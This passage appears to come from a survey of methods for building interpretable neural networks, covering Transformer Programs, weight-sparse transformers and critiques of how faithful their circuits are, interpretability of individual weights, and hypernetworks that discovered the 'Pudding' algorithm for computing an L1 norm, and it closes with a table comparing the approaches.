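These inputs were short, with at most 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and 8 for the others. Standard transformers did better on every task except the two histogram tasks, where the restricted network's built-in counting may have helped. In the hardest setting, with longer inputs and a larger vocabulary, standard transformers led by more than 50 percentage points. On finding names of people, places and organisations in news articles, the restricted network had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer, so the restrictions don't always reduce accuracy.

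A program can be exact and still be hard to understand. One of the learned sorters has about 300 lines, not counting the weights of its final classifier, although a person can write the same function in RASP with two attention steps. The learned program relies on many small rules of thumb, such as an attention head that attends to a 1 when filling the early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones. A reader can trace any single answer through the code with a debugger, but would struggle to explain why the whole program sorts correctly.

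Friedman and colleagues think the main problem is optimisation. For many of the tasks, they could write a perfect program within the restrictions, but training didn't find it. This is an argument for adding a reference algorithm to such networks. The results for the graph networks with discrete states support this argument, since those networks learned breadth-first search perfectly only when they were also trained on its intermediate steps.

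### Language models with very few connections

A milder restriction limits the number of connections and leaves everything else to training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Ordinary networks are hard to understand partly because their neurons take part in many unrelated computations. A neuron with only a few connections has less opportunity to do this.

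To measure the effect of sparsity, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it when every other part was frozen at its average value. These smallest parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary one that predicted code equally well.

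The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model has to produce the closing mark.

The circuit for nested lists gave a better test of understanding, because the researchers used it to predict a mistake. The model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. In a long list, the same number of open brackets gives a lower average, so the researchers predicted that the model would start to close nested lists with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Few of the studies that impose an algorithm test whether people can use the explanation to find a fault they didn't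 already know about.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

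The circuits may also misrepresent how the models work. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on children's stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the search could also find circuits for behaviour that the model didn't have. In one test, the correct next word was defined as "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which makes no sense in the sentence. A circuit of about 30 nodes could do this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she".

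Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many circuits were almost always wrong. Drori replaced deleted parts with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used averages, which may be more faithful. Drori concludes that the search is flawed and leaves open whether sparse training itself works.

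Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They delete one weight at a time and ask a language model for a short rule that predicts where in a text the deletion will matter. They count a weight as interpretable only if its rule also works reliably on new text. This was true of 15% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model. In a pair of models trained on stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the ordinary one. Sparse training thus makes a larger share of weights interpretable, but most of the non-zero weights still have no short description, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what it does.

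### Simple weights and an unexpected algorithm

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. In *Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks*, Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023) trained hypernetworks with a setting, β, that controls how strongly training rewards simple weights relative to accurate ones. The generated networks had to compute the L1 norm of 16 numbers, which is the sum of their absolute values.

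The researchers expected only one algorithm and found three. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ meaning $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, they are:

- **Double-sided**, the expected one, which adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ for every number. For 3 and −2, this gives 3 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 5.
- **Pudding**, which adds up all the numbers with their signs and then adds twice the size of each negative one. For 3 and −2, this gives 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.
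- **Convexity**, which approximates the answer by combining many randomly oriented curves.

Pudding was the most common algorithm, although the generated networks usually implemented it imperfectly. In principle, it needs only 17 hidden units for 16 numbers, while the double-sided algorithm needs 32.

Ordinary training produced a more accurate network with a much messier structure. The researchers could only hypothesize that it used an untidy version of Pudding. Some hypernetworks could also generate working networks for more numbers than they had trained on. These results cover only one very simple function, and the researchers identified the algorithms by looking at drawings of the networks, which would be difficult with a large network.

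### What each approach needs and costs

| Approach | What people must know beforehand | Cost in performance | Could it find an unknown algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a reference algorithm | The algorithm, and often which part of the network should run it | Varies from none to large, mostly with how well the algorithm fits the task | Only as a change to the known one |
| Decompiling after ordinary training | A list of simple operations to look for | None for the network, but the program may disagree with it on up to 10% of inputs | Yes, if it is short in RASP |
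| Transformer Programs | The kinds of operation to allow | Small on many short inputs, over 50 points in the hardest setting | Yes, but it may be hard to follow |
| Weight-sparse transformers | A task for which to look for a circuit | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power for equal ability | Yes, one small circuit at a time |
| Hypernetworks | Nothing about the algorithm | Higher error than ordinary training | Yes, on one simple function so far |

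A reference algorithm is most useful when people need to know where a variable will be before they train the network, perhaps because they plan to monitor or edit it. The other approaches don't let them choose the location. Using a reference algorithm can also reduce performance only slightly. On two of its three tasks, Tracr-injection lost less than one percentage point compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

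Decompiling suits someone who wants to know what an existing network does, because it doesn't require retraining the network or guessing its algorithm. Transformer Programs are better when even a small disagreement between the network and its description would matter, because the Python code gives the same answer as the network on every input. Of the four approaches without a reference algorithm, only sparse training has been tried on a language model with many abilities. Hypernetworks seem the most likely of the four to have taught people something new, since Pudding needs about half as many units as the algorithm the researchers had in mind.

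A model trained to be readable can also serve as the reference for an ordinary model, in place of an algorithm written by hand. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one. Maps translate each model's activations into the other's, and a loss keeps the two computations aligned. They then changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.
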